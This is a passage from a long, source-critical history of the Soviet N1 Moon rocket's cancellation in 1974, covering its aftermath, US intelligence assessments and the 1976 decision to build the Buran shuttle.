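Nearly all of this account comes from Mozzhorin, who told it many years later and is its hero. RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket* describes the same meeting but relies on his testimony, so it isn't independent evidence. Siddiqi, drawing on a 1994 Moscow newspaper article, places much the same speech at an earlier meeting, on 8 December of either 1972 or 1973. In that version, Ustinov asked whether it was still worth riding this horse, and Mozzhorin argued for dropping the lunar landing and keeping the rocket. He may have dissented twice, or two meetings may have merged in the retelling.

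The accounts of Komissarov's position also seem to conflict. According to Mozzhorin, in May he wanted the N1 stopped, but in August Chertok heard him ask whether they were now going to tear the rocket apart with their own hands. Perhaps Komissarov disliked Glushko's plans even more than he disliked the N1. The outline of the May meeting is still credible, because by mid-May Glushko was telling colleagues that the N1 would end, but the dialogue is less certain.

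### From the Politburo to Glushko's orders

The Politburo discussed the reorganisation of Mishin's bureau on 14 May. What followed took six weeks.

| Date in 1974 | Step | Effect on the N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | Ustinov's group agrees to end the programme | A joint decree to be drafted |
| 14 May | Politburo meets on the reorganisation | Opens the way for Glushko |
| 19 May | Grechko suspends further launches | No flights from the military's launch site |
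| 21–22 May | Government decree, then ministry order | Glushko replaces Mishin |
| 5 June | Glushko signs Order No. 54 | Development and manufacture stop inside the bureau |
| 24 June | Glushko signs an order ending the project | The date that Chertok and the company history give |
| 28 June | Afanasyev approves a new structure for the bureau | No post of N1 chief designer |

Pilyugin heard of the change from contacts in the Central Committee staff and telephoned Chertok on the evening of 15 May. The next day Chertok drove to see Glushko, who gave him 20 minutes. Glushko said that he had not sought Mishin's removal and was complying with a Politburo decision. But the Central Committee had accepted his condition that his engine bureau and Korolev's old bureau merge into a new organisation, NPO Energia. He intended to develop a new series of rockets in place of the N1, because he thought it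 would be stupid to land one man on the Moon ten years after the Americans. Chertok answered that several N1s with the new engines could build a lunar base in four or five years, with the money already set aside for the landing. Glushko rejected the idea, saying, "You can't build a lunar base using rotten engines."

Mishin was ill in hospital when the government dismissed him on 22 May, and he later said the news came as a complete surprise. Yevgeny Shabarov, one of his deputies, remembered being ordered to assemble with the others in the chief designer's office. Afanasyev walked in with Glushko, announced that the Politburo had replaced Mishin, wished them all success and left. It took two or three minutes. After Mishin came out of hospital, Ustinov passed on Brezhnev's thanks and an offer to help him find other work. Glushko cancelled Mishin's pass to the bureau.

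Siddiqi and the chronology at Astronautix both date Grechko's order suspending N1 launches to 19 May, three days before the dismissal. For seven years he had been unable to end a programme he disliked. Now that the Party's leaders had turned against it, he could at least stop the launches, because his forces ran the launch site.

The sources disagree about when Glushko stopped the work. RussianSpaceWeb prints the text of his Order No. 54, dated 5 June, which cites a ministry order of 22 May and the need to save resources. The order ended development of the N1 and its lunar spacecraft, and stopped the bureau's factory and its assembly building at the launch site from making the parts planned for 1974. In Chertok's account, on 24 June Glushko asked Boris Dorofeyev, the N1's chief designer, to prepare an order terminating the project. When Dorofeyev refused, Glushko wrote and signed it himself.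 Chertok calls the refusal the only open disobedience among the bureau's managers.

RussianSpaceWeb gives both dates, and the simplest explanation is that there were two documents. But Chertok also says that the June order shocked thousands of people and that his own department had remained hopeful until then. That is odd if an order to stop making parts had been in force for nearly three weeks. Either few people saw Order No. 54, or Chertok misdated the scene with Dorofeyev. The surviving text is the better source for what Glushko ordered, and Chertok for how the staff learned of it.

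Accounts also differ on who backed Glushko. The official company historians say he acted with the "tacit agreement" of Afanasyev, Keldysh, Smirnov and Ustinov. Georgy Vetrov, who wrote on the history of Soviet heavy rockets, maintained in 1995 that the Politburo had acted on Glushko's initiative and behind Afanasyev's back. Vetrov's version is hard to accept as it stands, because Mozzhorin puts Afanasyev at the May meeting and Shabarov saw him introduce Glushko to the staff. Afanasyev may well have disliked the decision, as his telephone call to Mozzhorin suggests, but he knew of it and carried it out.

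The Politburo decision that Afanasyev announced dealt with leadership and organisation. The joint decree that Ustinov had asked for did not come until February 1976. In the meantime, the state had put the N1's best-known critic in charge of the rocket and left him to stop it.

### Why the leaders gave it up

The failures made the N1 easy to attack, but the program survived the first three. The fourth destroyed officials' confidence in Kuznetsov. Mishin later wrote that Ustinov, Smirnov and Afanasyev had concluded that Kuznetsov would not make his engines reliable any time soon. In 1973 the leadership let two other bureaus look for substitutes. One, Glushko's, studied whether Proton engines could power the N1 and found that the rocket would lose too much lifting capacity.

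Chertok partly blames himself for the cancellation. Before the fourth launch, Afanasyev warned him and Dorofeyev that one more failure might end the programme. They still launched with the old engines, though they could have waited for the new ones.

Defeat in the race to the Moon can't explain the timing, since Apollo 11 had landed almost five years earlier. The end of Apollo probably mattered more. Once the Americans had stopped going, a Soviet landing would neither beat them nor keep pace with them. Mishin believed that Ustinov used the lost race to justify a decision that also helped his career, because Ustinov joined the Politburo and became minister of defence only after the N1 was cancelled. Ustinov did get both posts after the cancellation, but that does not show that the cancellation helped him get them.

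The lack of a customer mattered more. The military had never found a use for the N1, and only the Academy of Sciences could have given it a civilian one. When Keldysh told the May meeting that he had no programme for it, nobody else there was in a position to contradict him. Mishin tried to create a customer by proposing a giant station with both military and civilian tasks. His memorandum eventually reached Grechko, who by Siddiqi's account was only too happy to side with the critics. Ustinov similarly said in August that the Americans had flown to the Moon and now could find no work for the Saturn V.

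After President Nixon announced the American shuttle in January 1972, the officials had another project they could ask for. Keldysh was already arguing for a reusable system in May, and by the summer the government had ordered a draft resolution on one. The two projects were technically compatible. Barmin proposed launching a Soviet shuttle on an improved N1, and Mishin and Chertok made a similar suggestion to the ministry in 1976. But the projects would have competed for the same factories and budget, and the Party leadership wanted the shuttle.

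N1 veterans favour Glushko's old grievance against Korolev and his rocket as the explanation for the cancellation. However, Glushko was not at the May meeting, and in June he was carrying out a decision that others had made without him. Ustinov surely knew what Glushko would do with the N1, and could have chosen one of Mishin's deputies if he had wanted a compromise. Glushko's hostility explains how quickly and thoroughly he acted once he was in charge. He did not get his own programme, because Keldysh's experts later rejected his lunar base and Brezhnev would not approve it.

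The remaining factor was the officials' concern for their own positions. In the 1960s it had been safer for them to let the programme run than to tell the Politburo the truth about it, but by 1974 it was safer to stop. Chertok says that Smirnov and Komissarov guessed what Ustinov wanted, and that for each of them closing the N1 was less dangerous than risking another launch. Mishin could take the blame. VPK officials joked to Chertok that one guilty man had already suffered, and warned that anyone who made a fuss might be next.

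Besides fearing another failure, the leaders may also have feared a success. An engineer on the programme recalled that a successful flight of No. 8L would have required "new investments that would be both considerable and immediate". Siddiqi finds this perhaps the most compelling of the explanations that circulated at the time. It fits what happened, because the leaders stopped the programme with a finished rocket almost ready to fly. However, the evidence for it is an engineer's guess about the leaders' motives, and the leaders had excluded the engineers from the decision.

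Together, these causes suggest that the N1 had been vulnerable since about 1970 and that Ustinov decided when it would end. He had shielded the programme from bad news in 1966, and once he turned against it, nobody of equal rank would defend it.

### Would the fifth rocket have flown?

The engineers thought the leaders had ended the program at exactly the wrong moment. Kuznetsov had spent years on a new version of his engines. His designers reduced the load on the bearings of the oxygen pump, the part the State Commission had blamed, and changed its seals and heat-resistant coatings. They also made the engine reusable, so the factory could now fire every one before installing it in a rocket, instead of testing only a sample.

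According to Chertok's figures, Kuznetsov's bureau test-fired 76 of the new engines 220 times in total. It restarted 24 of them and fired one ten times without an overhaul. Early in 1974 Raikov, who had warned about the old pump, joked that the engines no longer needed the KORD monitoring system.

Engineers had also changed the rest of No. 8L. They fitted dampers to the propellant lines, which addressed Kuznetsov's complaint about pressure shocks, and put filters at the inlets of the oxygen pumps. They improved the fire extinguishers and made KORD react faster. They also discussed a system that could separate a failing first stage early and let the upper stages make up the loss, which might have saved the fourth flight. Pilyugin was confident in the new digital control system, which had steered the fourth rocket until its tail exploded.

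The 220 engine firings known in 1974 were encouraging but could not prove the N1's first stage safe. The stage had 30 engines. If each has a probability *p* of exploding during a flight, all 30 survive with probability (1 − *p*)^30, which falls quickly as *p* rises. If each engine explodes once in 100 flights, the stage has about a 74 per cent chance of surviving. Chertok does not say that all 220 firings succeeded, but even if they did, the true failure rate could plausibly have been as high as 1.4 per cent. This follows from a standard statistical rule that puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* successes and no failures. At that rate the stage would survive only about two flights in three.

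Later tests were much more persuasive. Kuznetsov continued testing at his own risk until January 1977. According to Siddiqi, 40 first-stage engines ran for an average of 7,000 to 14,000 seconds each without failure, when certification required 600. Even the lower average gives a total of 280,000 seconds, equivalent to more than 80 first-stage flights. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of losing an engine on any one flight was probably below 4 per cent. This estimate is generous, because long runs on a test stand are weak evidence about ignition or the effects of 30 engines shaking one another. But the tests suggest that Glushko was wrong to call the new engines rotten.

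It was still unclear how the engines would behave together. The leadership doubted that Kuznetsov could get 30 of them to work perfectly on flight after flight. In support of those doubts, RussianSpaceWeb cites the American Antares rocket, which flew with leftover N1 engines, far fewer than 30 to a rocket, and had one launch end in a catastrophic explosion. The comparison is a little unfair because those engines had spent decades in storage. A stronger reason for doubt is that nobody had ever fired the N1's complete first stage on the ground, and No. 8L would also have flown without such a test.

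Glushko made his fullest case against the N1 on 13 August 1974, when Ustinov came to NPO Energia to hear its plans. Astronautix's *Energia* describes the meeting as a session of the VPK that decided the rocket's fate. In Chertok's account it was a consultation, which Ustinov chaired in Korolev's old office, and work on the N1 had already virtually stopped. Glushko presented his new rockets and asked for 12 billion roubles for a programme that extended to Mars. Barmin crossed out the rockets on the blackboard and wrote in favour of an improved N1, which he said could fly within a year. His support carries some weight because the second N1 had destroyed his launch pad, though he also hoped to use the rocket to build a lunar base.

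Glushko replied, "I maintain that the N-1 transports air." He said the N1's empty first stage weighed two and a half times as much per unit of volume as the Saturn V's, its second stage five times as much and its third three and a half times. He also said that low pressure under the tail reduced the rocket's thrust by more than 750 tonnes, and that recovering it would take five more engines.

These figures came from a rival. Even if correct, they concern the N1's efficiency and are little evidence of whether it would have flown. Astronautix's *N1F* gives the improved rocket a lift-off thrust of 4,530 tonnes and a mass of 3,025 tonnes. Even if all of Glushko's 750 tonnes are subtracted from the thrust, it still exceeds the weight by a quarter. The heavy structure reduced the rocket's payload, which was 105 tonnes to orbit, compared with the 140 that Ustinov quoted for the Saturn V.

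Ustinov pointed out that Glushko was criticising the N1 for having 30 engines when the largest of his own new rockets would have 28 combustion chambers on its first stage. Glushko answered that each engine would have four chambers, so the stage would have only seven engines. The distinction is fair, because the oxygen pump was the part that had exploded in flight, and fewer engines meant fewer pumps. His rockets also consisted of blocks that a factory could test-fire and ship whole, which would have avoided Korolev's original mistake. But none of their engines existed yet, and Pilyugin predicted that nothing would fly before 1979.

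The engineers made one bad argument about cost and one reasonable one. Barmin said that the state had already spent four billion roubles on the N1 and must use them, which is no reason to spend more. Chertok told his own staff that a lunar programme with new rockets would take at least eight years and cost five to six billion roubles more than one with the N1. Siddiqi's totals support Chertok. The N1 and its spacecraft had cost 3.6 billion by January 1973, out of a planned 4.97 billion that covered sixteen flight rockets. The plan left less than 1.4 billion to spend, though earlier plans had been far too low. The saving mattered only if the country still wanted to go to the Moon, and by May 1974 its leaders did not.

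Sources differ on when No. 8L would have flown. Siddiqi gives August 1974, Chertok and RussianSpaceWeb the end of 1974, and Astronautix the third quarter of 1975. The programme's record makes the later dates more likely. Smirnov, who had spoken in favour of closing the programme, admitted in 1991 that even the upper leadership had generally expected the next launch to succeed. Chertok was more cautious and told his staff that the N1 would begin to fly "after one or two launches".

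The leaders therefore had good reason to give up the lunar landing, but much less reason not to launch No. 8L. The rocket was nearly complete, so a launch would have cost little compared with what the state had already spent, and it would have tested Kuznetsov's engines in ways a firing stand could not. Mozzhorin had asked only for such a launch in May. A failure would have settled the argument, but after a success Ustinov would have had to tell the Politburo that the rocket worked and the state had no use for it.

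## How the N1 cancellation was carried out and hidden

Glushko's orders stopped work on the N1 in June 1974, but a joint decree formally ended the program only in February 1976. During those 20 months, hundreds of enterprises outside NPO Energia still had N1 work in their plans and no instruction to drop it.

Many of their managers learned of the change by word of mouth. Pilyugin, whose factory made the control system, heard about it third-hand and phoned Chertok angrily. He had put off other projects for the N1 and wanted to know what to do with "tons of instruments and cables". The Progress Factory in Kuibyshev, which built the rocket, already had raw materials for vehicles up to No. 14. Kuznetsov flew to Moscow to see his minister. When Chertok visited the rocket ministry a few days after the order, the clerks who handled the N1 were in shock and had stopped passing papers from desk to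 desk.

Boris Shchegolkov, an aviation industry veteran on the VPK staff, compared Glushko's order with the evacuation of 1941. The government had then ordered aircraft workers in Moscow to stop production, load their machines onto trains and leave for the east, but also to start building aircraft as soon as they arrived. Glushko was closing thousands of workplaces without saying what they would make next. Shchegolkov said that in the old days heads would have rolled. Nobody was punished, because everyone assumed that Glushko had the consent of his minister and most likely of Ustinov.

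### The August review and its 70,000 workers

The meeting of 13 August 1974, at which Glushko attacked the N1's design, was mainly about what would replace it. Chertok quotes the dialogue at length, but he calls the day a Friday when it was a Tuesday, so his quotations call for some caution. By his account, Ustinov opened by saying that the Politburo wanted to know why no cosmonaut had landed on the Moon, and that exploring it would remain the main task "but in a new capacity". Two months after the work had stopped, the Party leadership was still not saying that it had given up the Moon.

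In his 12-billion-rouble plan, Glushko promised a permanent space station in 1979, a lunar expedition in 1981 and flights to Mars in 1983. His largest rocket would lift 250 tonnes. Barmin, the launch-pad designer, thought the real cost would be twice as high and that nobody needed such a rocket. He argued that Glushko was repeating Korolev's mistake of choosing a launcher first and looking for missions afterwards. The criticism of both men was fair, although Barmin himself wanted to keep an existing launcher.

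Komissarov, the VPK's deputy chairman, asked the meeting to imagine an American president telling Congress to write off four billion dollars for one rocket and grant another 12.5 billion for the next. The whole world would laugh at him, Komissarov said, but in the Soviet Union nobody was even reprimanded.

Nobody at the meeting promised Glushko the money. Serbin, from the Central Committee staff, said that the state did not have 12 billion roubles and would struggle to spend it if it did. He thought the urgent question was how to make the best use of 70,000 highly qualified people. Afanasyev had counted 40,000 employees at NPO Energia and 30,000 at the Progress Factory who worked on Energia's projects. The ministry also intended to set up engine production in Omsk, which would add another 20,000. Ustinov put the total, including immediate subcontractors, at more than 250,000.

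In Chertok's account, nobody suggested that the workforce might shrink. Glushko promised to schedule the new programme so that no factory stood idle. The Progress Factory could start at once on learning to make the six-metre tanks for his new rockets. The Moscow factory that built the space station hulls had station No. 5 to work on, and he would vote for a No. 6 to fill any gap in production there. An official who thinks this way can accept the end of a project fairly easily, but will want another of about the same size.

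Replacement work eased the N1's end for some groups much more than for others. Chertok's engineers were busy preparing for the launch of the Salyut-4 station in December 1974 and the docking of a Soyuz spacecraft with an American Apollo in July 1975. In the summer of 1974 he told his staff that people on those projects faced more work instead of termination, and he remembers that the new assignments gradually dulled their grief over the N1. The Progress Factory had only the prospect of building tanks for a proposed rocket that so far existed only on posters.

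Kuznetsov's engine builders did worst. When the government later assigned the main engines of Energia, the N1's successor, it gave them to Glushko's old bureau and to one in Voronezh. Kuznetsov so had less reason than the others to move on, which may help explain why he kept testing N1 engines until 1977.

The review ended without a decision. Ustinov asked for a draft resolution on the new programme within "a month, perhaps two". The next morning Glushko told his deputies that he wanted rival organisations to compete with Barmin and other suppliers whose attitude he disliked. Chertok replied that competing designs would add 150 to 200 per cent to costs and schedules, and that nothing would happen without a VPK decision to fund them. Glushko had stopped the N1 at his own organisation with a signature, but he needed several ministries and the Politburo to start its replacement.

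### The protests

Dorofeyev had refused to draft the stop order, but the other protests came from outside the bureau. The boldest was from the military officers who had prepared and launched the rocket at Tyuratam, the Kazakhstan site now known as Baikonur. Their minister had opposed the N1 for years, but they had spent much of their careers on it. Contrary to the traditions of military discipline, the Party committee of their test directorate met all night and wrote to the Presidium of the Twenty-fifth Party Congress. The officers asked only to launch rockets No. 8, No. 9 and No. 10, which they said were already prepared.

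The letter never came before the Congress. Party officials told the officers that their main task was now the reusable space system, which would require converting the N1's assembly building and launch pads. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the officers risked charges of insubordination but received only a lecture.

RussianSpaceWeb presents the meeting as an immediate reaction to Glushko's order. The meeting appears to have taken place later, because the letter was addressed to the Congress, which opened on 24 February 1976, a week after the decree that created the reusable system. The officers who wrote to it had probably kept hoping for well over a year. They had some reason to, since rocket No. 8 was still at the launch site and no decree had cancelled it.

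Andronik Iosifyan, who headed one of the N1's major contractors, wrote to the Central Committee on his own initiative and called the termination an error of principle. An acquaintance on the Committee's staff phoned and asked him to come and collect his letter. The call kept his complaint off the record, and RussianSpaceWeb interprets it as a favour that spared him real consequences.

Several contractors also complained to their ministries, but none of the protests reversed the decision. The protesters were appealing to the same Party and government offices that had agreed to end the programme, and they could not turn to the public because the rocket was a state secret. The authorities had little need to punish the protesters, and probably wanted the same officers and contractors to work on the next rocket.

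### The write-off of February 1976

Officials had put off the formal decision partly because they feared blame. A few days after the August review, Barmin gave Chertok, Pilyugin and Bushuyev a fuller explanation. He said that when a project ends, an official's first task is to report to his superiors that he has strengthened its management. Ustinov could tell the Politburo that the lunar programme was continuing under stronger management, because the state had built a powerful new organisation under a famous engine designer. In a year or two, when it became obvious that the Moon programme had lapsed and the reusable system still wasn't flying, the leadership could blame Afanasyev.

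Barmin was angry when he said this, and he was guessing at Ustinov's motives, but his account fits how Ustinov had spoken about the Moon at the review. It also explains why delay was attractive, since no one had to defend the loss while the decision remained unwritten, and the money saved by stopping was available anyway.

In February 1976, once there was a replacement for the N1, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers finally terminated the N1-L3 and wrote off its costs. On 17 February they issued the decree on the reusable system.

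The officials probably waited because they feared blame. The new programme probably explains when they stopped waiting, since a loss of that size was easier to present together with the project that would absorb its workforce.

The size of the loss varies from one account to another.

| Roubles | Where the figure comes from | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Barmin and Komissarov in August 1974; RussianSpaceWeb | Spending up to the stop |
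| 4.5 billion | The newspaper *Izvestia*, 1989 | The landing project as a whole |
| 5 billion | Chertok, on the summer of 1974 | The loss that officials expected to write off |
| 6 billion | Chertok, on February 1976 | The loss they did write off, in 1970s prices |

The lowest figure matches Siddiqi's total of 3.6 billion for the rocket and its spacecraft by January 1973. If spending then continued at roughly 0.3 billion a year, the average for 1966–70, it would have reached about 4 billion by June 1974. A write-off could reasonably be larger, since it might include half-built rockets, suppliers' stocks and buildings with no other use, and restating old spending in 1970s prices could have raised the total. Chertok gives no breakdown, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, the state had spent about 4 billion when it stopped and wrote off about 6 billion in all.

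Komissarov told the August meeting that a rouble was worth about a dollar in the rocket industry. At that rate, even 6 billion roubles was less than a quarter of the $25.4 billion that NASA reported for Apollo.

### Scrap metal and surviving engines

In 1976, workers dismantled two fully assembled N1s, No. 4L and No. 8L, along with a full-scale prototype and components for as many as seven more, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Glushko reportedly ordered workers to dispose of all the remaining hardware and documents and made no effort to save anything for a museum. Spite may have played a part, but keeping even one rocket of that size would have been expensive, and the launch site needed the assembly building for the next programme.

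Residents of Tyuratam reused pieces of the tanks and shrouds as storage sheds, gazebos and playground shelters, some of which were still there decades later. According to a persistent rumour, only one rocket was reused this way, and the disposal teams buried the other in pieces when they ran out of patience and money.

Until then, Soviet leaders could have changed their minds and launched within months, but afterwards they would have had to build the rocket again.

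By 1974 Kuznetsov's factory had built about 100 of the new reusable engines, and his bureau stored many of them in Kuibyshev instead of scrapping them. They were small enough to keep in a warehouse and, unlike the rocket, were useful without the rest of the programme. In the 1990s the American company Aerojet bought several dozen, refurbished them and renamed them AJ26. Two of them powered the first stage of Antares, a rocket that carried cargo to the International Space Station.

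On 28 October 2014 an Antares exploded seconds after lift-off from Virginia. NASA's investigators traced the explosion to the oxygen pump of one of the old engines, where rotating and stationary parts had probably rubbed together. In 1967 Raikov had warned Chertok of the same danger in the first N1 engines. The accident counts against the N1 veterans' belief that Kuznetsov had removed the danger completely. It does not show that No. 8L would have failed, because the failed engine was about 40 years old and several earlier Antares flights had succeeded.

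### Silence at home

The Soviet government had kept its lunar goal secret, so it did not have to announce that it had given it up. Its representatives had sometimes denied that the effort existed. In July 1963 a leading Soviet scientist told the British astronomer Bernard Lovell that Moscow had no Moon programme, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret at Complex J*. That may have been close to the truth at the time, because although Korolev was already building the N1, the decree ordering a landing came a year later.

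Foreigners soon knew more than Soviet citizens did. In November 1969 Time's *The Moon Disaster at Tyuratum*, citing American intelligence sources, reported that a giant rocket had exploded on its pad that summer. Barmin complained in 1974 that the foreign press wrote openly about the failures and that "only our people aren't supposed to know the truth". He added that Brezhnev had to field questions about the Moon from visiting foreign leaders.

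Even so, the silence had some effect abroad. In 1974, the year work on the N1 stopped, the American newscaster Walter Cronkite told viewers that the Russians had never been in the Moon race.

Soviet readers learned of the rocket in August 1989, fifteen years after Glushko's order, when the government newspaper *Izvestia* published an essay by its science journalist Sergei Leskov. *Fighting Each Other* recounts how censors had repeatedly rejected the essay, although the press was by then freer than it had ever been. The essay appeared only after a senior minister personally approved it. Chertok could not publish under his own name until the late 1980s, and for most of those fifteen years a Soviet official who wanted to learn from the N1 had no public account to consult.

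### What American intelligence could see

American satellites photographed the N1's launch site from the start. In *The Moon in the crosshairs*, Day and Siddiqi identify the first sign of the site as a photograph from the summer of 1963 that shows barracks for construction workers. Analysts called the site Complex J and the rocket the J vehicle, later TT-05. By about 1967 they had concluded that the Soviet programme could not compete with Apollo, according to The Space Review's *Peeking behind the iron curtain*.

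American analysts were much less successful at detecting events that left no mark on the launch site. In June 1969, four months after the first N1 crashed, the intelligence agencies' joint estimate found "no evidence that the program is experiencing major technical difficulties". The rocket had come down too far from the pads for anyone to be looking there, and it never flew high enough for the American radar in Turkey to detect it. In the 1971 estimate, analysts mistook the failed launch for a cancelled one, writing that the Soviets had apparently planned a launch for 22 February 1969 and called it off for unknown reasons.

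Seismic sensors detected the second failure, an explosion on 3 July 1969, and a satellite passed over the site a month later. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)* describes how Jack Rooney, a photo-interpreter in Washington, shouted when he looked at the film under his microscope. It showed that one of the two lightning towers was down, the grilles over the flame trenches had collapsed, and scorch marks surrounded the pad. Less than a day after the explosion, cosmonauts who had seen it attended the American embassy's Independence Day party in Moscow and did not mention it.

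The best test of whether outsiders could foresee the cancellation is the CIA's *Soviet Space Programs* (1973), an estimate that the other agencies endorsed. It was completed on 20 December 1973, less than five months before Ustinov's meeting. The analysts wrote that the Soviet Union still appeared to be working towards a landing, and they expected the rocket to keep failing at least through 1974. They thought cosmonauts could reach the Moon by the end of the 1970s if later launches succeeded, but that one more major failure would push the landing into the 1980s. They did not consider the possibility that the leadership would abandon the rocket.

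Yet they had noticed most of the conditions that led to its end. They noted the programme's long delays and apparent low priority, and judged that the Soviets now put space stations first. They had evidence of disillusionment with crewed flight and had heard complaints that space spectaculars took resources from the military. They still forecast no significant long-term cuts to Soviet space spending. That forecast may well have been right, because the state moved the N1's people to other space projects. Total spending was therefore a poor guide to whether any one project had survived.

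The decision to cancel the N1 had not yet been made in December 1973, so the estimate did not miss a signal in the usual sense. It is harder to determine how soon the agencies knew once the decision had been made. Richelson (2015), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program*, lists general estimates on Soviet space for 1973 and 1983, with only narrower studies in between, so the declassified estimates do not settle the question.

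In the first years, satellites could give analysts little evidence of the cancellation. The Space Review's *The sounds of distant thunder* reports that Complex J was dormant through the 1970s, but nearly two years had also passed between the second and third N1 launches, while engineers redesigned the rocket and used the surviving pad. The last launch was in November 1972, so the new gap did not exceed the earlier one until about the end of 1974, six months after Glushko's order. Even a longer gap could have meant another redesign, and the rocket that would have settled the question was in pieces or indoors.

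Clearer evidence came when the Soviets reused the site. Satellites detected new construction near Complex J in 1978 and at the complex itself in late 1979. In May 1981 they photographed workers altering the two giant transporters that had carried the N1 to its pads, apparently to fit a different rocket. In *Soviet Heavy-Lift Launch Vehicle and Space Shuttle Orbiter Facilities* (1984), which dealt with that successor, the CIA dated the N1's cancellation to early 1974, which was right to within a few months, but still counted three launch failures instead of four.

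## Buran from its approval in 1976 to its only flight in 1988

In 1981 workers were altering the N1's transporters for the Energia rocket, which the Soviet leadership had ordered together with the Buran orbiter in a joint decree of 17 February 1976. Siddiqi ranks that decree among the three that probably mattered most in the civilian space programme. Yet twenty months before it was issued, the state's own institutes had found that a shuttle made little economic sense for the Soviet Union.

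### A shuttle that would not save money

When President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle in 1972, NASA defended it on cost, saying that a reusable winged orbiter would replace existing rockets and make launches up to ten times cheaper. Mozzhorin's institute, TsNIIMash, did the calculations and found no saving, so it did not believe this. In a 1995 interview quoted in The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*, Mozzhorin recalled that the Americans had been launching less than 150 tonnes a year and bringing nothing back, but now planned to launch 1,770 tonnes a year on 60 flights and return 820 tonnes to Earth.

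In June 1974, the month Glushko stopped work on the N1, TsNIIMash and five other institutes finished a joint study of the country's future launch needs. They concluded that copying the shuttle made little economic sense.

Soviet analysts reasoned that if the shuttle could not pay for itself, NASA's explanation must be a cover, and that the real purpose was probably military, since the Pentagon openly planned to use the shuttle. The shuttle did turn out to cost more than ordinary rockets, but NASA's explanation was not a cover, because the agency had believed its own forecasts.

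The analysts disagreed about what the hidden weapon was. Mozzhorin's researchers thought the Americans wanted to test laser and particle-beam weapons in orbit and bring them back to Earth for adjustment, which would explain why the shuttle could land with 14 tonnes aboard. Cathleen Lewis, a Smithsonian curator who specialises in the Soviet space programme, told National Geographic that the Soviets expected the shuttle to capture or destroy satellites. The disagreement did little to weaken the case for a Soviet shuttle, because the proposed answer to each threat was to have a similar vehicle.

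Keldysh seems to have made the argument in this general form. Barmin, the launch-pad designer, told Chertok in August 1974 that Keldysh had suggested to Ustinov that the reusable system was strategic and now mattered more than the Moon, and that the Americans must get an "appropriate response". Barmin may not have heard the conversation himself. But a few days earlier, at the August review of Glushko's plans, Afanasyev had said that his ministry already had the task of producing a crewed reusable system on a par with the American one.

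Officials at that review could not agree on whether the armed forces needed the shuttle. Afanasyev wanted a launcher for 30-tonne loads, mainly for reconnaissance satellites. Komissarov, the VPK's deputy chairman, replied that the heaviest Soviet reconnaissance satellite weighed no more than 12 tonnes and that the Ministry of Defence did not need a 30-tonne capacity. According to Astronautix's *Buran*, the military wanted a vehicle comparable to the American shuttle for strategic parity. *Buran* also reports that the chief designers preferred smaller reusable capsules or spaceplanes, but the leadership overruled them.

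The first stated aim of the February 1976 decree was to counter the measures that "the likely adversary" was taking to expand the military use of space. The decree did not name the American shuttle. Its other aims included research towards space weapons based on "new physical principles", general work for defence, the economy and science, and the delivery of crews and cargo to space stations. The Ministry of Defence was to set the technical requirements, but the leaders had already fixed the most important ones. The system had to carry 30 tonnes into a 200-kilometre orbit and bring 20 tonnes back. The American shuttle's figures were 29.5 and 14.5 tonnes. RussianSpaceWeb's *Buran reusable orbiter* records that until June, engineers were still choosing between a winged orbiter and a "lifting body", a craft whose fuselage provides the lift. The Soviet Union had therefore fixed its shuttle's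 payload before its shape, with no cargo of that size in prospect.

### The dive on Moscow

Memoirs usually give the programme a more dramatic origin. In 1976, at the Institute of Applied Mathematics, which Keldysh directed, the mathematicians Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze wrote a secret study of the shuttle's purpose. Day's *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle* reports that historians knew of the study only by reputation until a Russian researcher, Pavel Shubin, found and published it.

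The Space Review's *Target Moscow* describes Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze's argument, which works by elimination. They put the orbiter's weight at 68 tonnes, about two-thirds of everything the shuttle took to orbit, so an expendable rocket of the same size could have carried about three times as much cargo. The shuttle did even worse in orbit, because it was too heavy to change its path by much. It had an advantage only in the atmosphere, where its wings let it glide about 2,000 kilometres to either side of its course.

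The American Air Force had demanded that ability so that a shuttle launched from Vandenberg, its base in California, could land there after one orbit. The Earth's rotation carries the base about 2,000 kilometres east during a 90-minute orbit, so the shuttle would have to glide that far to reach it. The two mathematicians concluded that single-orbit military flights from Vandenberg were the shuttle's main purpose. They reckoned that these flights would cross Eastern Europe or the Soviet Union from the south, while most Soviet early-warning radars faced north.

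They then worked out how the shuttle could attack Moscow. It would dip into the atmosphere and release a nuclear bomb at an altitude of 67 kilometres, and the bomb would hit the city three to four minutes later. The shuttle would use its lift to climb out again, fire its engines briefly and glide back to California.

The plan had an obvious flaw, which the study does not address. The shuttle's cargo doors were on its back and could not open during re-entry. The study also relied on a faulty translation that turned the Pentagon from an important future user into the main one, and on the mistaken belief that one of NASA's published reference missions passed over Moscow, when NASA had designed it to avoid Soviet territory. The study was right, though, that military requirements had shaped the shuttle. Day points out that another of those missions required it to retrieve a load of 11,340 kilograms,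 the weight of a large secret American reconnaissance satellite.

Dated documents rule out a 1998 account by Boris Gubanov, who became chief designer of Energia-Buran in 1982. He wrote that Keldysh had sent a report based on this study to the Central Committee, and that Brezhnev, with Ustinov's active support, had then ordered countermeasures. Sikharulidze quotes this account with approval in the 2017 memoir *Космические встречи* ("Space Encounters").

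| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Six institutes find little economic sense in a Soviet shuttle |
| August 1974 | Afanasyev says his ministry already has the task of matching the American shuttle |
| Early 1975 | Okhotsimsky proposes a study of the shuttle's purpose; Keldysh doubts that one man can work it out |
| 17 February 1976 | The joint decree orders the Soviet system |
| 26 February 1976 | The institute prints a first version of the study |
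| 24 March 1976 | Keldysh signs the study |

Keldysh signed the study five weeks after the decree. Sikharulidze's recollections make it unlikely that Keldysh had heard the conclusions earlier and passed them on by word of mouth. He remembers Keldysh allowing half an hour for the briefing and staying for two and a half, because the argument was gradually winning him over. The Space Review dates that briefing to late March. Emil Popov, a VPK official, told the historian Bart Hendrickx in 2005 that the study had played no part in the decree. Popov was also speaking from memory, nearly thirty years later, but the dates support him and, unlike Gubanov, he had attended many of the meetings that led to the decree.

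The decree's first aim shows that fear of a military shuttle came before it. TsNIIMash had suspicions of its own, although it isn't clear when its researchers formed them. So the memoirs are right that fear of the American shuttle led to Buran, but wrong about which document was involved.

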